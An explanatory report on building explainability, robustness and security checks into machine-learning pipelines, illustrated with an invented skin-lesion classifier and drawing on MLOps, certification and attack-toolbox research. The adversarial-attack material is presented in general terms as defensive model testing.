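# Building explainability, robustness and security checks into machine-learning development pipelines

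## What a development pipeline is and what the three kinds of check ask

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs with their diagnoses, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. Then they count how often the model is right on examples they held back from training. Data and code keep changing, so organisations that depend on a model have to repeat these steps, and many automate them. A pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that turns data and code into a trained, evaluated and released model.

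MLOps (machine learning operations) covers the practices and tools for building, releasing and maintaining models with automation and version control. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) describes it as an extension of DevOps, the practice of running software development and operation as one automated process.

Developers have long judged models mainly by accuracy, the share of right answers. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) say in *Trustworthy AI* that accuracy is far from sufficient. Developers also need to know why a model gives its outputs (explainability), whether it still works when its inputs change (robustness) and what an attacker could do to it or learn from it (security). A team can add existing tests for all three to the pipeline so that they run on every new model, as the accuracy test does.

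### One model's way through the pipeline

Suppose a group of clinics uses version A of a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and suspicious. New photographs have come in, and the team proposes replacing version A with version B. The classifier, the clinics and all their numbers are invented, but the steps follow Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a technical guide last reviewed in 2024, and *Practitioners guide to MLOps*, a longer Google white paper by Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut (2021).

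Data preparation comes first. The pipeline extracts the labelled photographs and compares them with a schema, a description of the fields and values that the data should have. If a field is missing or holds unexpected values, the run should stop so that people can investigate. If instead the statistics of the data shift, for example because a new camera makes every picture darker, the patterns have changed, and Google Cloud treats that as a reason to retrain. The pipeline then splits the photographs into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set. It stores the dataset version, the splits, the summary statistics and any anomalies it found, and each of these stored products is called an artefact.

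Training produces the model file. The pipeline stores this file along with the version of the training code, the settings, the logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Large language models go through the same step, but their training often starts from a model that someone else has trained, and the pipeline must then record exactly which model was used.

During evaluation, the pipeline runs the new model on the test set. Suppose version A gets 4,550 of 5,000 test images right (91%) and version B gets 4,600 right (92%). The pipeline stores these figures for the whole set and preferably for segments of it, such as individual clinics, because a better average can hide large differences between them.

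The model registry is the central store of model versions. Each entry holds the model, the software it needs to run, its documentation and its evaluation results. Teams use it to review, approve and release a version, and to roll back to the previous one if the new one performs badly. At release, engineers package the model as a service and check that it accepts the expected input and responds fast enough. They then often run it alongside the old version for a while. In a canary deployment, the new model handles a small share of real requests. In a shadow deployment, it receives copies of requests while users still see the old model's answers. Engineers then monitor the model by logging requests and predictions, and a fall in performance can trigger another run of the pipeline.

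A metadata store links these artefacts by recording, for every run, the versions of the pipeline's components, who or what started the run, the parameters, the location of each artefact and a pointer to the previous model. An engineer can use this record to trace a model back to the snapshot of the data that trained it, which Salama and colleagues call lineage analysis. Later test results depend on the record because a robustness score is evidence about one model file and one version of the test data, and without it nobody can tell which model and data were tested.

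### What continuous integration adds

Continuous integration means automatically building and testing a system each time its code, data or configuration changes. It grew out of extreme programming, a style of software development in which programmers merge their work into a shared code base at least once a day. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025) traces the strict form of the practice to Kent Beck, who wrote in 2000 that all tests must pass or the team discards the change.

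For machine learning, the tests have to cover data, schemas and models as well as code. Google Cloud suggests some quick ones, such as testing that the training error falls from one iteration to the next, that the model can memorise a few sample records (if it cannot, something in the training code is probably broken), and that no calculation divides by zero. Without continuous integration, data scientists do each step by hand, typically in a notebook, an interactive document that combines code with its results. They hand the finished model file to engineers, and a new version appears a couple of times a year. Google Cloud says this manual process may be enough where models rarely change.

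Many projects have worked without continuous integration. Bernardo and colleagues cite a 2022 count by Rzig and colleagues, who found a continuous-integration service in only 37% of 4,031 machine-learning projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. That figure is old and a poor guide to what companies do in private, but the reasons behind it are probably less dated. Bernardo and colleagues surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 projects, and 75% expected machine-learning projects to take longer to build and test than other software, citing model training, large datasets and heavy computation. Yet 69% thought short builds were important. Every check a team adds to the pipeline makes it harder to keep builds short.

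Testing a model is also difficult in principle. An ordinary software test pairs an input with its known correct output, which testers call an oracle. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that nobody can write down a trained model's output in advance, and that the output for the same input may change as the model learns from more data. A dermatologist can label a photograph, but one wrong answer does not make a classifier defective, since every classifier errs sometimes. So a test of a model usually measures how often it is right over many inputs, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough.

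### Metric, check and gate

Version B's 92% is a metric, a number that describes the model. A check tests one property of a model, its data or its files and records the result, for example that the pipeline ran a given model file on a given version of the test set, on a given date, and got 92%. A gate is a rule that lets the model go on to the next step or stops it, depending on the results of checks. An example of a gate is "Register the new version only if its accuracy is at least that of the version in use."

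Distinguishing metrics, checks and gates helps because they fail in different ways. A metric may be correct while the check behind it ran on last month's file, and even a flawless check does little good if the gate's threshold was chosen carelessly or no gate uses the result. Google Cloud makes a similar distinction between evaluation, which produces a set of metrics, and validation, which confirms that the model is fit to deploy. Because nobody is watching during automated retraining, Salama and colleagues call data validation and model validation the gatekeepers of the process.

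*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early gate of this kind for machine learning. The system lets a developer write a condition that a new model must meet and specify the tolerated error and required reliability of the test. For example, a developer can require an accuracy estimate within one percentage point, with a reliability of 0.999. Such a guarantee requires labelled test data, and much of the work went into reducing the number of labels to a practical level, such as 2,000 per test.

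Some checks don't produce a number. Checking a file's digital signature shows whether it is valid, and a dermatologist may write down her opinion of a set of explanations. In every case, people choose the rule the gate applies. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, leaves the choice of metrics and the precise thresholds to human judgement.

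Version B would pass an accuracy gate because it makes 400 errors, compared with 450 for version A. The hypothetical team does not yet know why B makes fewer errors. B may have learned more about lesions, or it may have learned something about the photographs that happens to correlate with the diagnosis, and some of the gain could be chance. The team also cannot tell from the totals how many images A got right and B now gets wrong.

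### Three questions that accuracy leaves open

**Explainability** is the extent to which people can find out why a model gave a particular output. NIST distinguishes explainability, which covers how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which covers why, including what the output means to the user. In a pipeline, the two are usually combined. A common check computes attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. For a photograph, the result is a map of the regions that contributed most.

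**Does the model still work when its inputs change in specified ways?** The international standards bodies define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Testing this requires naming the circumstances, so for a pipeline, robustness means how well a model maintains its performance under specified changes to its inputs, such as blur, dim light or a different camera. A good result applies only to the changes tested. Bayram and Ahmed distinguish robustness from resilience, which is recovery after a breakdown such as a hardware failure.

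A security check examines what an attacker could do to a model or learn from it. NIST calls a system secure if it can protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised access and use. The common concerns it lists include poisoned training data and the theft of models or the data used to build them. A security check therefore starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

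Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model err. They can reasonably be classed under either robustness or security. Li and colleagues discuss them under robustness, while NIST and the EU's AI Act put them under security. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists them with data poisoning in the paragraph on cybersecurity. Unlike natural disturbances such as dim light, they target a model's weak spots, so a model can hold up well under random noise and still fail under a much smaller, carefully chosen change. A team should decide whether this test belongs with its robustness or its security checks, or the people responsible for each may assume that the others run it.

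A model can pass two kinds of check and fail the third. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that was trained to diagnose skin lesions and relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Suppose a team runs all three kinds of check on such a model, with the following hypothetical results. The model passes the robustness check because the ink stays visible when the team blurs and darkens the test photographs, so accuracy holds. It passes the security check because nobody has tampered with the model file and the attacks in the team's threat model fail. It fails the explainability check because the attribution maps put the weight on the ink.

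Accuracy on held-out photographs did not reveal the fault, because those photographs had the ink marks too. In the clinic, the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis before a doctor has made any marks, so the cue is missing. A robustness check on pictures with the ink edited out would also have exposed the fault. But somebody has to suspect the ink before writing that check, and an attribution map is one way to notice the problem.

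### Why the tools grew up apart

These checks developed separately from pipelines. Li and colleagues observed that most academic work on trustworthiness dealt with the algorithmic properties of models, and that the approaches were fragmented. Pipelines came from people who ran software, and the literature on them started later. Bayram and Ahmed searched the Web of Science index and found 25 publications on "trustworthy AI" for 2018 and 238 for 2021; for "MLOps" they found one for 2019 and 16 for 2021. Researchers probably wrote much of their code for explanations and attacks before they had a pipeline to fit it to. As late as 2023, *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* reported no publications that focused on a pipeline architecture with support for explainable AI (XAI).

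Marijan and Gotlieb write that machine-learning researchers use "testing" to mean estimating a model's accuracy on held-back data, while software testers use it more broadly to mean checking the behaviour of a whole system, including its robustness and reliability. Established security scanners are made for ordinary software, and *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) warns hospitals that they cannot simply run them on machine-learning models.

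The parts have since moved slightly closer together. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms. They found pipelines that block a model when it misses a safety threshold, and one architecture, SPATIAL, that shows resistance to attack, stability of explanations and data drift on a single dashboard. However, most mechanisms covered an isolated part of a model's life, and few studies showed long-term use in real production. Selecting the studies involved a good deal of judgement, and the two screeners' agreement at the full-text stage was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) similarly concludes that few complete systems use fairness audits and explanations as gates that can stop a release.

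### Why a test in a notebook lapses

With separate tools, people naturally open a model in a notebook, run a toolbox on it and file the report. Suppose someone on the invented team did this for version A and found nothing wrong. The team might reuse that report for version B without checking B, because B comes from the same code and mostly the same photographs, and its accuracy is close to A's.

D'Amour and colleagues tested the assumption behind that. They took production-grade pipelines for images, medical imaging, language and health records, and trained the same model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random decisions in training. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data, but on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour, some did well where others did badly. These differences between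 copies pointed to the pipeline as the cause, whereas an equal drop in every copy would more likely have come from the training data.

They call the cause underspecification. Training looks for a model $f$ that makes the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ small on data like the training data, where $X$ is an input, $Y$ its correct answer and $\ell$ a penalty for error. Many different models can reach almost the same low loss. The criterion does not distinguish a model that relies on the lesion from one that relies on the ink, so the seed may determine which one training produces. Version B could therefore have the fault when version A does not, even though nobody changed the code. The same variation weakens any claim that B is better than A, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues for medical imaging.

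Automation also gives a practical reason to build checks into the pipeline. A pipeline may retrain on a schedule, when new data arrive or when performance drops. Some services that Salama and colleagues describe retrain several times a day, which is too often for someone to rerun the checks by hand in a notebook. *SecMLOps* (2026) calls for security checks in every pipeline run instead of a single validation step, and *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) calls for periodic revalidation of robustness against attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, this requirement starts to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system.

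A team that retrains twice a year can still run its checks by hand in a notebook, as long as it reruns them on each new model file, with the same test data and settings, before release.

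## Connecting evaluation tools to the pipeline

Teams that frequently retrain their models need the pipeline to run the evaluation tools, pass them the right model file and save the results. Most of these tools are suited to manual use in a notebook, so connecting one to a pipeline requires a small amount of wrapper code. A mistake in that code can produce a plausible result that doesn't measure what the team intended.

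### From a change to a stored result

The pipeline starts a job when it detects a trigger, such as a code commit, a new dataset version, a finished training run or a scheduled date. For the invented skin-lesion team, storing the new photographs triggers data preparation and training, and the finished file for version B then triggers the checks. The job should pass on the exact identifier of that file. If it passes on "the latest model" instead, another training run may finish partway through the checks, and the remaining checks will then run on a different model.

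Evaluation tools accept models in different forms, so engineers write an adapter, a short piece of code that presents the model in the required form. The adapter determines how much of the model the tool can access.

Some methods need only a model's predictions, so they work even when the model runs on another company's servers. They alter an input, for example by greying out a patch of a photograph, and compare the predictions before and after. LIME and KernelSHAP, two common attribution methods, work this way, as do tests with blurred or darkened photographs. Explaining one photograph this way may take hundreds of predictions.

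Other methods need gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, how much the model's error would change if that pixel changed slightly. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, show how close an attack is to ordinary training. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small on fixed data. An attack keeps the model $f_\theta$ fixed and looks for a change $\delta$ to one input $x$, within a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, that makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the right answer $y$ large:

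$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

With gradients, the tool can compute whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Without them, it has to work this out from many separate predictions, which takes longer and may miss a weakness.

A few methods, such as scans of the model file and explanations that examine the network's inner layers, need the weights themselves (the numbers that training adjusted).

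The pseudocode below sketches an adapter for the invented classifier and the function that runs a check through it.

```
class LesionAdapter:
    offers = {"outputs", "gradients"}

    load(path, expected_hash):
        stop if hash(path) != expected_hash
        model = read(path)
        model.evaluation_mode()        # no training-only randomness

    predict(photos):                   # pixel values from 0 to 1
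        return model(resize_and_normalise(photos))

# order: benign, suspicious
    gradient(photos, labels):
        return derivative of loss(predict(photos), labels)
               with respect to photos

run(check, adapter, data, settings, seed):
    if check.needs is not in adapter.offers:
        return record(status = "not run", reason = "no access")
    set_all_seeds(seed)
    return record(status = "completed",
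                  result = check(adapter, data, settings))
```

The comments in the code mark places where adapters can fail without raising an error. If the tool expects pixel values from 0 to 255 and the adapter supplies values from 0 to 1, an attack of size 2, which should be invisible, can turn a black pixel white. If the tool and the adapter order the classes differently, a good model scores very badly, which someone will notice. If the model is left in training mode, parts of it may be switched off at random, so its score drops a little and varies from run to run, and this may go unnoticed for months.

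The "not run" status exists because a check that could not start has not failed, so a gate that checks only for failures would let the model through.

The same arrangement works for language models, with prompts as input and text as output. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, builds each evaluation from a dataset of prompts, a solver that obtains the answers and a scorer that marks them. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the adapter usually has access only to its outputs, and it cannot hash the model file because the team does not have it. The team then has to store the provider's exact model name, the standing instructions it gave the model and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The provider may still change something without changing the model's name, so it makes sense to store the full answers as well as the scores.

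### Pinned versions, seeds and the record

Pinning means naming the exact version of every piece of software a job uses, so that the job does not automatically switch to a new release. Engineers often do this with a container, a package that contains a program and the libraries it needs. Pinning also makes it harder for someone to slip a tampered release of a tool into the pipeline.

With a fixed seed, random choices such as the sample of photographs or an attack's starting point are the same in every run. Results can still differ because some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order. A team can measure this variation by running the same check on the same file several times. If version B's score moves by 0.3 points between such runs, a difference of 0.2 points between A and B is too small to show that either version is better.

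MLflow is an open-source program that stores the settings, metrics and files of each training run. It can also evaluate a model on a dataset and store the resulting metrics with the run. How complete this record is depends on what the team supplies. Soklaski and colleagues criticize popular experiment trackers, including MLflow, for giving only "shallow" summaries of a system. Their library, hydra-zen, saves the full configuration of the software alongside the results of every run, in a text file that the team can use to start the same run again.

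The evaluation tool belongs in the record too. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, recommend storing its repository address, release or commit identifier, date of execution, dependencies, configuration, known limitations and maintenance status. Adding these fields to the model and data versions gives a record like this one, in which every value is invented:

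```
check:        accuracy under blur
status:       completed
model:        lesion classifier B, file hash 7c1e...
test_data:    lesion-test version 12, 5,000 photographs
tool:         repository address, release 2.4.1, commit 90ab...
environment:  container hash, framework version, processor type
settings:     blur radius 1, 2 and 4 pixels
seed:         1234
result:       4,560 / 4,480 / 4,150 correct
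limitations:  simulated blur only
tool_status:  last commit 40 days before the run
started_by:   training run 318
```

Counts are more useful here than percentages because a later reader can work out the uncertainty from them. The team should also keep the prediction for each photograph, since only these predictions show which lesions version A got right and version B gets wrong.

### Which checks run when

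Checks take anywhere from seconds to days, so running all of them after every change would stop development. The number of predictions a check requires is a rough guide to how long it takes. Measuring version B's accuracy takes 5,000 predictions, one for each test photograph. Testing six kinds of disturbance at five strengths takes 150,000. An attack that adjusts each photograph in 50 steps, at four strengths, takes a million, and every step also requires a gradient. At an illustrative speed of 500 predictions a second, these checks would take 10 seconds, five minutes and well over half an hour.

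| When | Checks for the invented classifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to code or configuration | Data schema; adapter on ten stored photographs; whether the training code can memorise a few records; known flaws in software libraries | Seconds to minutes, without full training |
| After every training run | Accuracy overall and per clinic; blur and dim light; a short attack on 500 photographs; attributions for a fixed set of photographs | Minutes to an hour or so |
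| Before release | Stronger attacks; membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data; several training runs with different seeds; a dermatologist's reading of explanations | Hours to days, and people's time |

The sorting should also take into account what each change could affect. For example, a new routine for resizing photographs can alter the model's response to blur even without retraining, whereas fixing a typo in the documentation cannot. A change to the preprocessing code should therefore start the checks in the second row as well.

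Teams often keep full training out of continuous integration. It can take hours or days on expensive processors, and most of the practitioners whom Bernardo and colleagues surveyed thought short builds were important. Training is also partly random. If a newly trained model scores half a point lower, the developer cannot tell whether the latest edit or the random seed caused the drop, and people soon learn to ignore a test that fails by chance. Training on medical photographs in a hosted build service would also require sending patients' data to that service.

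Teams usually compromise by having continuous integration test the training code on a handful of records and leaving the full training to a scheduler, a program that queues long jobs and sends them to suitable machines. But they then discover faults that appear only in full training later, when the code may contain several other changes besides the one that caused the fault.

### The Zurich pipeline

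Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) did connect code changes to training. They built their pipeline for certAInty, a project with the Swiss certification company CertX. According to ZHAW's *certAInty* page, the project ran from November 2022 to December 2024 with a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs. It aimed to create a certification scheme, a procedure for an outside body to assess whether an AI system meets legal and technical requirements.

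In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues (2025) describe how the scheme turns laws into tests. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and derived objectives from them. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which may be a process, a document or a technical method. For example, one objective is that the applicant should define metrics for performance and reliability. As the means of compliance, the applicant chooses a suitable set of metrics for each task, states the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice.

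*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) connects the technical means to algorithms. For example, it links the need for a measure of uncertainty to expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. Suppose version B is about 90% confident in its answers on 1,000 photographs and is right on 820 of them (again, invented numbers). It is then eight points overconfident in that group. The calibration error averages such gaps over all levels of confidence.

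The figures that Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues give for each area add up to 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Reliability, which includes robustness, has 105 means, transparency has 53, and cybersecurity has 17. Human oversight has the most objectives, 62, and the team found that area hard to automate because it depends on how people interact with the system. The researchers keep the objectives and means in Jira, commercial project-management software, where each objective is a parent entry with its means of compliance below it. A certifier copies this base project for each client and works through the copy.

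The technical pipeline runs alongside Jira and consists of these parts:

- GitHub stores the versions of the code, and its automation service, GitHub Actions, reacts to changes.
- Apache Airflow schedules the longer jobs.
- Oxen stores the versions of the data.
- MLflow stores the settings, metrics and model versions.

In the pipeline described in *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI* (Billeter, Denzel and colleagues, 2024), a change to the model's code starts the training and explanation jobs, and MLflow stores the resulting weights and metrics. A change to the data starts the data jobs, which prepare the training set and produce prototypes (typical examples) and noisy samples (based on the noise in the training data) for later tests. The pipeline then retrains the model, evaluates it, and generates explanations and reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence.

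Preparing test material during the data step makes sense because the disturbances in the robustness test then resemble the noise in the actual photographs, and each set of noisy samples belongs to a known dataset version. However, if the test material changes with every dataset version, a score may improve only because the new test is easier, so the team would also need a fixed test set.

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues ran their tests mainly with five open-source libraries, and added original code from research papers. Captum, Alibi and AIX360 produce explanations, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) attacks models, and UQ360 measures uncertainty. The team identified 95 methods for assessing AI models and more than 55 metrics, then chose 50 methods and 35 metrics for empirical testing based on relevance, execution time, computing requirements and reliance on available information.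 It is not quite clear what the 95 methods cover, because the introduction places them under explainability, robustness, safety and security, while a later passage places them under reliability.

The whole pipeline runs in containers and can be hosted on a company's own machines. Denzel and colleagues acknowledge that cloud services offer similar features, but privacy concerns prevent many companies from sending data outside the company. Developers can use the pipeline to track their own model, and certifiers can use it to test a client's.

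The team tried the workflow on two computer-vision tasks, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. The skin-lesion system, which sorts magnified images into benign and malignant, is real, unlike the invented classifier in this report. It was a demonstration, though, and Denzel and colleagues state that it is unrelated to their industrial partners' applications. Project slides by Weng list the industrial cases as confidential. According to a ZHAW news item, the vehicle test covered various weather conditions, and CertX already uses the framework.

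Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues write that the two cases demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they give no results from either, such as test scores, faults found or missed, false alarms or running times. They also do not compare the pipeline with an assessor working by hand. Billeter and colleagues likewise claim that the automatic feedback keeps inadequate models out of production, but they do not report a model that it stopped. The papers are good evidence that a small group can assemble such a pipeline from free tools, but they do not establish whether it catches bad models.

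### Three other designs

ZHAW combined several general toolboxes, each of which connects to the model differently. Soklaski and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory argue against toolboxes that try to support every machine-learning framework, because in their experience the code becomes brittle and hard to build on. Their rAI-toolbox therefore works only with PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, and follows its conventions closely. An engineer who can write a PyTorch training loop will recognise the loop that runs an attack, because it uses the same kind of optimiser to alter the photograph instead of the model.

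The same loop can also produce an explanation. It creates an adversarial example when the optimiser changes an image to increase the model's error. With a different optimiser and the opposite sign on the loss, it moves the image towards features the model associates with a chosen class. This process turned noise into images of what a network associates with a black widow spider, a jay and a burrito. A single connection to the model can therefore support both robustness and explainability checks, as long as it supplies gradients.

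To show how this scales, they compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist attack. They listed the two models and five attack strengths, and hydra-zen launched a job for each of the ten combinations and saved its configuration. The results form two curves of accuracy against attack strength. The skin-lesion team could produce the same kind of curves for versions A and B by changing the model names in one line.

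Soklaski and colleagues also test the toolbox. The correct adversarial example isn't known in advance, so they use property-based testing, which checks general properties that the code should satisfy. For example, attack code often contains a projection $\Pi$, which pulls an oversized change back within the permitted limit. Projecting a second time should change nothing, so $\Pi(\Pi(x))=\Pi(x)$ must hold for every input $x$. A library called Hypothesis generates varied inputs, 100 by default, and searches for one that breaks the rule. The skin-lesion team could test its adapter the same way, for instance by checking that a photograph gets the same prediction alone as in a batch.

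The Dutch police instead designed their Explabox to work with a wide range of models. It accepts any Python function that takes inputs and returns classifications or numerical predictions, so it needs only the model's outputs. *The Explabox* (2024) divides the analysis into four steps. "Explore" describes the data, "examine" measures performance and lists the wrong predictions, "explain" runs methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, and "expose" changes the inputs and compares the results. For example, converting every text to capitals shows whether the model depends on upper and lower case. Users can read the results in a notebook, on a web page or in a fixed report. A pipeline needs the programming interface, which lets other programs fetch the results.

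The first full release of Explabox handled only text, and its developers listed support for images and the comparison of several models as future work. The invented team would have needed both. Explabox's security test is also modest. It looks, for instance, for characters that crash the model, which is useful for a text classifier but will not find an attack optimised against the model.

Neither team measured how much time its design saves. The Lincoln Laboratory paper supports its claim of simplicity with short code listings, and the police paper supports its own by describing the software and the setting in which the police use it. The choice between the two designs depends mostly on the model. A team that works in PyTorch and worries about attackers needs access to gradients, while a team with many kinds of text models, including some it bought, may prefer a tool that runs on all of them.

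Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany started from an audit catalogue, a list of what an auditor checks in a finished AI system. *Towards Trustworthy AI Engineering* (Helmer, Martens and colleagues, 2024) describes their work with a company of more than 1,500 people that builds software for German health insurers. The company's machine-learning projects pass through seven levels of maturity, from first idea to production, with a quality gate between levels.

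The catalogue contained 242 requirements. The researchers and experienced employees looked for irrelevant ones to drop but found none. They turned the requirements into development tasks, assigned each task to a maturity level and merged similar ones, which left 82 tasks. They then rewrote the tasks as decisions. For example, "Analyse your training data for bias" became a question about whether bias could be an issue in the project and, if so, what to do about it. Developers answer in a decision record, which holds the decision, the people involved, the arguments for and against, the methods used and related files.

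The company tried this in two projects that had just begun. In one, the record templates led the team to notice that its planned software would reach the third of four levels of autonomy, leaving people little control. The team discussed the dangers, and the outcome influenced the proposed architecture. None of the automated tools above could have found this, because there was no model yet to test.

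Helmer and colleagues call the results promising, but their evidence comes from the design stage, and no audit had taken place. They also aimed to keep extra effort to a minimum, but do not report how many hours the 82 tasks take.

For the invented team, decision records and automatic checks would complement each other. The team could use a decision record to explain why it tests blur up to a radius of four pixels, perhaps because a clinic's worst camera produces about that much, and the result record would show how version B performed. If the team keeps no decision record, somebody who later finds the threshold inconvenient can change it without knowing what it was for.

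### Keeping the tools running

A connection that works today may break when PyTorch, Python or the tool itself changes. Owotogbe and colleagues examined how well developers maintain the tools that robustness checks depend on. They began with 11 known tools, searched GitHub for more, screened 334 candidates by hand and ended with 28 repositories. They counted a repository as active if its main branch had at least one commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

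Five tools were active (ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart), 22 were inactive, and one was archived, which makes it read-only. ART, the attack library in the Zurich pipeline, is by far the largest active tool, with 109 contributors and backing from a foundation. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, but its last commit was in 2023.

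The researchers estimate that half of such projects become inactive within 40.63 months of their first commit. They use this figure in their introduction and discussion, but one paragraph of their results gives 34.7 months and different survival rates, without explaining the difference. The calculation includes only 27 projects, so the data probably don't support an estimate more precise than "about three years".

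A tool labelled inactive may still be usable. A small library that implements one attack correctly may need no further work, and some developers maintain their software on other branches. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to check that an inactive tool still works with their current software before relying on it.

Even an active project may be slow to resolve issues. Across 903 closed issues, ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close each one. A team whose release depends on a fix cannot wait that long, so it needs someone who can repair the tool locally or a second tool to switch to.

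The narrow range of attacks these tools support may be a more important gap for security. Evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a finished model makes a mistake, account for 89.1% of the supported attacks. Far fewer tools cover poisoned training data, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) or the theft of a model through its outputs. A team can therefore run dozens of attacks and still have tested mainly one kind of threat. Coverage of model types is also uneven, with only 10.7% of the tools targeting large language models. The search that found these 28 tools covered only Python projects on GitHub and took at most ten results per query, so more tools exist.

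Upgrading an evaluation tool can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose version A of a model scored 61% under attack, and version B scores 57% after the team upgrades its attack library. The new release contains a stronger attack, and version A scores only 54% when the team retests it with that release, so B is the better model. Whenever a tool changes, the team should rerun it on the model in use before comparing scores. To do this, the team needs to have kept that model, its test data and its adapter.

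### What holds teams back

The software is mostly free, but connecting it to the pipeline takes people's time. Billeter and colleagues found that MLOps tools lack common standards, so practitioners have to write their own code to connect data and models. Each adapter is short, but every new combination of model, framework and toolbox may need another, and someone has to maintain them all.

Engineers also have to learn the methods. The developers of Explabox call testing and explaining models difficult and laborious because there are so many techniques, each with its own learning curve. One person may not know both how to set up continuous integration and how to choose an attack strength. The health-insurance contractor in the Fraunhofer study had long experience with ordinary software but still worked with outside researchers to turn the audit catalogue into tasks.

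Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev (2024) observe in *From Guidelines to Practice* that a guideline may call for fairness without saying which of the many fairness metrics to use. They also note that existing tools cover only one or a few qualities and do not guide the whole development process. From 39 research articles, they collected 34 techniques, such as monitoring training data and evaluating robustness, and they propose building these into cloud platforms for AI development. This would spare small teams much of the work of connecting tools to their pipelines, but it would not suit the companies that, as Denzel and colleagues report, cannot let their data leave their premises. A team that relies on a platform's built-in checks also depends on the provider to keep them current.

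This work contains few direct measurements of the effort, mostly describing obstacles from experience without counting hours. The Zurich project's budget is a poor guide because it covered a whole certification scheme as well as a pipeline, and a team that adopts existing tools should need far less. A team can start cautiously with one check that needs only the model's outputs, such as accuracy under blur, and connect it completely, from the trigger to the stored record. It can then use the time this took to estimate the effort for the next check.

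People will still have to review explanations after the evaluation tools are connected to the pipeline. Billeter and colleagues point out that most explanation methods depend on human interpretation, so the pipeline cannot monitor them automatically, and that automated scores for explanations may not match what people find useful. The pipeline can produce 200 attribution maps for version B overnight, but a dermatologist still has to find time to examine them.

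## Explainability checks: what the model relies on

The team in the example wants to know whether version B bases its diagnoses on the lesion or on something else in the photograph, such as the ruler that doctors often lay beside a lesion to show its size. Most explainability checks start with attribution scores, and two common ways to calculate them are Shapley values and integrated gradients. Both methods are exactly defined, but someone must still decide what input the model should receive when a feature is absent.

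### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to unify several attribution methods under the name SHAP. SHAP divides a model's score among its features in the same way.

Suppose version B gives one photograph these scores for "suspicious", depending on what the photograph shows (all numbers are invented):

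| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Ruler mark only | 0.6 |
| Lesion only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The ruler's contribution depends on whether the lesion is already there. If the ruler is added first, it raises the score by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. If it is added second, it raises the score by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The lesion adds 0.1 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. For this photograph, version B relies on the ruler more than twice as much as on the lesion.

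With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive. Let $F$ be the set of all features, $S$ a group of features that does not include feature $i$, and $f(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half.

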